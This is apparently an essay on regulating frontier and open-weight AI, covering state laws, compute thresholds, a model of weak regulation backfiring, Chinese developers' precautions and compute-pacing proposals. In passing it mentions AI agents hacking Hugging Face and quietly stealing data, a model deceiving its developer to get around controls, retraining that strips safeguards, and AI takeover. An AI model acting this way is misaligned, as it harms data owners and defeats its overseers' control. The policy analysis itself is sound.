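Even the richest developers need some government help to test their models. In its June 2026 plan for federal regulation, OpenAI pointed out that the government has classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defence that no company can replicate. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the plan, agrees that these are real assets. But the government would need security clearances and ways of sharing data before it could use these assets to test models, and Khan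 writes that neither yet exists in a usable form.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The risk from smallpox fell when most laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over. That can't work for a model whose weights are already public, because people can keep copying it. Legal conditions on its use don't solve the problem either. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited. Quarantine can end an outbreak after a virus escapes, as it probably did in Beijing in 2004, but there is no equivalent for files on thousands of private computers.

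A copy of an open-weight model is much easier to hide than a level-4 laboratory. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes much more equipment, but anyone can rent it. Inspectors could visit every level-4 laboratory in the world, but nobody could list every place that holds a popular open-weight model.

Training a frontier model, by contrast, still usually takes a large data centre and a company with a name and address. A minimum standard for open-weight developers therefore has to apply before they publish a model, and it has to allow for what users will do afterwards. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which people accidentally weakened a model's safeguards when they retrained it for another purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

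### Whom the current laws miss

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. It covers open and closed models. Because open-weight developers can't easily monitor misuse after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who will build on the model. Companies that don't sign the code are still subject to the Act. Signing isn't strong evidence of care, since Mistral had reportedly committed to the code by July 2025 and came last in the Future of Life Institute's index a year later.

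California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed their own frontier AI laws. All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). They define a large frontier developer as a company that trains such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Latham & Watkins compares the laws' main requirements.

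| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

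The compute threshold may already be too high. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has probably trained at least one model above the threshold, which would make it a frontier developer under these laws. But a rival could match many of Claude's abilities without crossing the threshold, and none of the three laws would apply to it.

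The gap will grow if training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today will take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then reproduce a model that these laws once covered without having any obligations under them. California's original bill offered more protection against this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed models below the threshold from the bill and took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. According to the National Law Review, the state's technology department must instead review the definitions every year and may recommend changes.

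Lowering the compute threshold would bring in more developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in November to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations because he thinks it would burden small developers and give rich ones an advantage. He puts leading models at around 10²⁷, but Anthropic's figures suggest that a model can be near the frontier with far less computing power. His worry about costs is reasonable, and a law could address it by using a low compute threshold to decide who must test for dangerous capabilities, while requiring the expensive paperwork only from large companies.

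Revenue is a poor guide to danger, especially for open-weight developers, which may earn little from models that millions of people use. Under the amended RAISE Act (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), a company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold must report critical incidents and publish a short report on each new model, with basic facts such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. The company doesn't have to publish a safety framework or its assessments of catastrophic risk. The section on penalties for missing documents and unreported incidents also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one might break these rules without paying a fine.

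On paper, the laws cover foreign developers and open-weight releases. New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. Deploying includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes that the three laws cover effectively every major frontier developer in the world. But collecting a penalty from a company with no American office or assets would be much harder.

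Even for companies that do pay, the penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. New York's registration rule could put more pressure on foreign developers, because the state will publish a list of developers that have filed, so customers could see who is missing.

These laws mostly don't cover people who adapt an existing model. Under New York's definition, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. Someone who downloads a large model and retrains it with little computing power to stop it refusing requests would probably not qualify.

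### Rules that leave the standard to the company

Even a developer covered by the laws can choose much of its own standard. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government ways to check what they say about them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. This is sensible for companies that take the work seriously, but a less careful company can write an undemanding framework and comply with it. New York penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which may encourage them to promise less.

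Illinois's audits will catch some broken promises. The auditor can't have a financial stake in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. But it assesses whether the developer has followed the law, not whether the developer's safeguards are strong enough. Audits under ISO 35001, the standard for laboratory management, have a similar weakness.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, which the law's author, Scott Wiener, called a mistake. New York's law could also miss serious incidents. It counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without injuries, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that quietly steal data could fall outside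 both provisions.

The incident changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, California announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Mandatory standards would leave less for companies to decide if those standards set a minimum level of protection.

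A federal law could set one standard for the whole country. Under OpenAI's June plan, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release, but it couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would do much more to restrain a careless developer, because it would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. OpenAI's plan would also override the state laws, and Khan warns that if Congress did that before the federal tests were ready, there would be no working minimum standard.

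### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

A minimum standard can even reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies. A general company builds an AI system and makes it somewhat safe. An adapter then prepares it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

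Say the general company raises safety to x and the adapter raises it further to y. If they split the revenue equally, and the other constants in the model are 1, their profits are

general company: ½y − x²

adapter: ½y − (y − x)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as it brings in. Each stops at 0.25, so the product has a safety of 0.5. Suppose a regulator now requires only the adapter to reach 0.49. The general company can stop investing in safety because it knows the adapter will have to make up the difference. The adapter does just enough to comply, so the product's safety falls to 0.49. The table shows what happens under this rule and others.

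| Rule | Safety added by the general company | Final safety | General company's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Adapter must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| General company must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

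With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. The rule at 0.38 cuts safety by almost a quarter, far more than the one at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, there is always some weak requirement on the adapter that reduces safety, however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A requirement at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety, but it may leave the adapter with almost no profit.

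Regulating both companies works much better. In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without any rule. Without a law, a promise to reach this outcome wouldn't be credible, because the adapter would save money by doing less once the general company had invested. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The theorem depends on the strong assumptions that customers reward safety, that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rule perfectly, and that the adapter can add safety but never remove it. Many people who download an open-weight model pay its developer nothing, and some download it to remove its safeguards. The theorem therefore doesn't describe attackers. It is a much better fit for a company that builds a medical or legal product on someone else's model.

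The American state laws regulate the original developer and leave out most adapters, which is the opposite of the gap that backfires in the model. Laufer and colleagues warn that this could give adapters a "free pass" to profit from risky uses. A good standard would cover both, making the original developer responsible for what the AI model can do and the adapter responsible for how people use it.

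### Precautions at Z.ai and Moonshot

Two Chinese developers of open-weight models took new precautions in 2026. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws.

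This was more caution than Z.ai had shown with GLM-5.2, but it gave defenders very little time. After two weeks, defenders who fix half of the vulnerable systems every month would still have more than 70% left to fix, and those who take six months to fix half would have about 95% left. Z.ai had also created part of the danger by training GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and the model beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of that skill. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

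As a precaution, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That doubled the model's failure rate, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and an attacker would still much rather have the new model than the old one.

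One test can't show how hard it would be for an attacker to put the missing knowledge back, or whether the ability to carry out a long attack fell as much as the score. The result also isn't evidence about biological weapons, for which a developer would have to remove different material.

The companies' reasons for doing this are also unclear. They may have been worried about misuse, but they also had commercial reasons to look responsible. In July the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, and Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea (Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Such limits would threaten the companies' access to American customers. If that threat persuaded Z.ai and Moonshot to be more careful, outside pressure can work even without a law that applies directly to Chinese companies. The timing fits this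 explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it.

These cases suggest that a developer with weak safeguards can improve, but they don't show that the most careless developers will. Z.ai scored above four other companies in the July index, which didn't grade Moonshot. Each company also took its precaution for only one model and could drop it for the next.

### Fewer developers, or less research at each

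Letting only a few developers train the strongest models would be the closest equivalent to closing smallpox laboratories. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 18%. With three developers, it falls to 6%. But unlike demand for smallpox samples, demand for AI would remain. If the three developers took over all the work of the other seven and risk rose in proportion, the total could return to about 18%. Having fewer developers reduces risk only if those that remain are more careful or if the total amount of dangerous work falls.

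Governments could restrict the most dangerous work directly, without choosing which companies may do it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. They estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (extremely fast progress once AI can improve itself) by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a stronger international agreement.

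Such agreements depend on finding the computers. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers share research openly while inspectors monitored every cluster of computers large enough to exploit it. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argues that Anthropic's figures undermine this plan, because a cluster too small to attract inspectors might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. A reply points out that the figures describe most of the year's Claude models, and that the most capable may have used more. The objection is still serious, because the number of places to check would rise quickly as inspectors looked for smaller clusters.

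OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree not to go beyond a certain perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they can better understand and monitor AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes common measures but points out that this one leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to do much of their useful work. A company could respect the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning instead.

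Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also support such a limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but think other proposals are better. They note that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear well within the limit. A careful company probably wouldn't cheat like this, so the limit could restrain it more than its less careful rivals.

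Any limit on the leaders would also give slower developers time to catch up. Suppose the leader stops at a capability of 90, and a poorly guarded rival at 70 gains 5 points every month. The rival reaches 90 in four months, and attackers can then get from it whatever the leader's safeguards deny them. Stopping at 90 may still be much safer than letting everyone reach 120, but the limit would need to come with a minimum standard for every developer that reaches it.

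Limiting the number of developers would also concentrate power. A few companies could charge high prices, influence the officials who regulate them and decide who gets access to the best AI. If the government chose the companies, it could reward its allies and shut out its critics. Fewer developers would probably mean less variety in alignment research too, so one mistaken assumption could affect every leading model. Even ordinary safety rules can help keep the number of developers small. Khan compares audits and tests before release to a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it was trying to join the leaders.

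A licence is less open to this objection if any developer that meets a published safety standard can get one, with no fixed quota. A government could pay for a small company's tests so that a lack of money didn't stop it from qualifying. It would also need an independent body to hear appeals, since a company that lost its licence might otherwise be unable to find out whether the reason was safety or politics.
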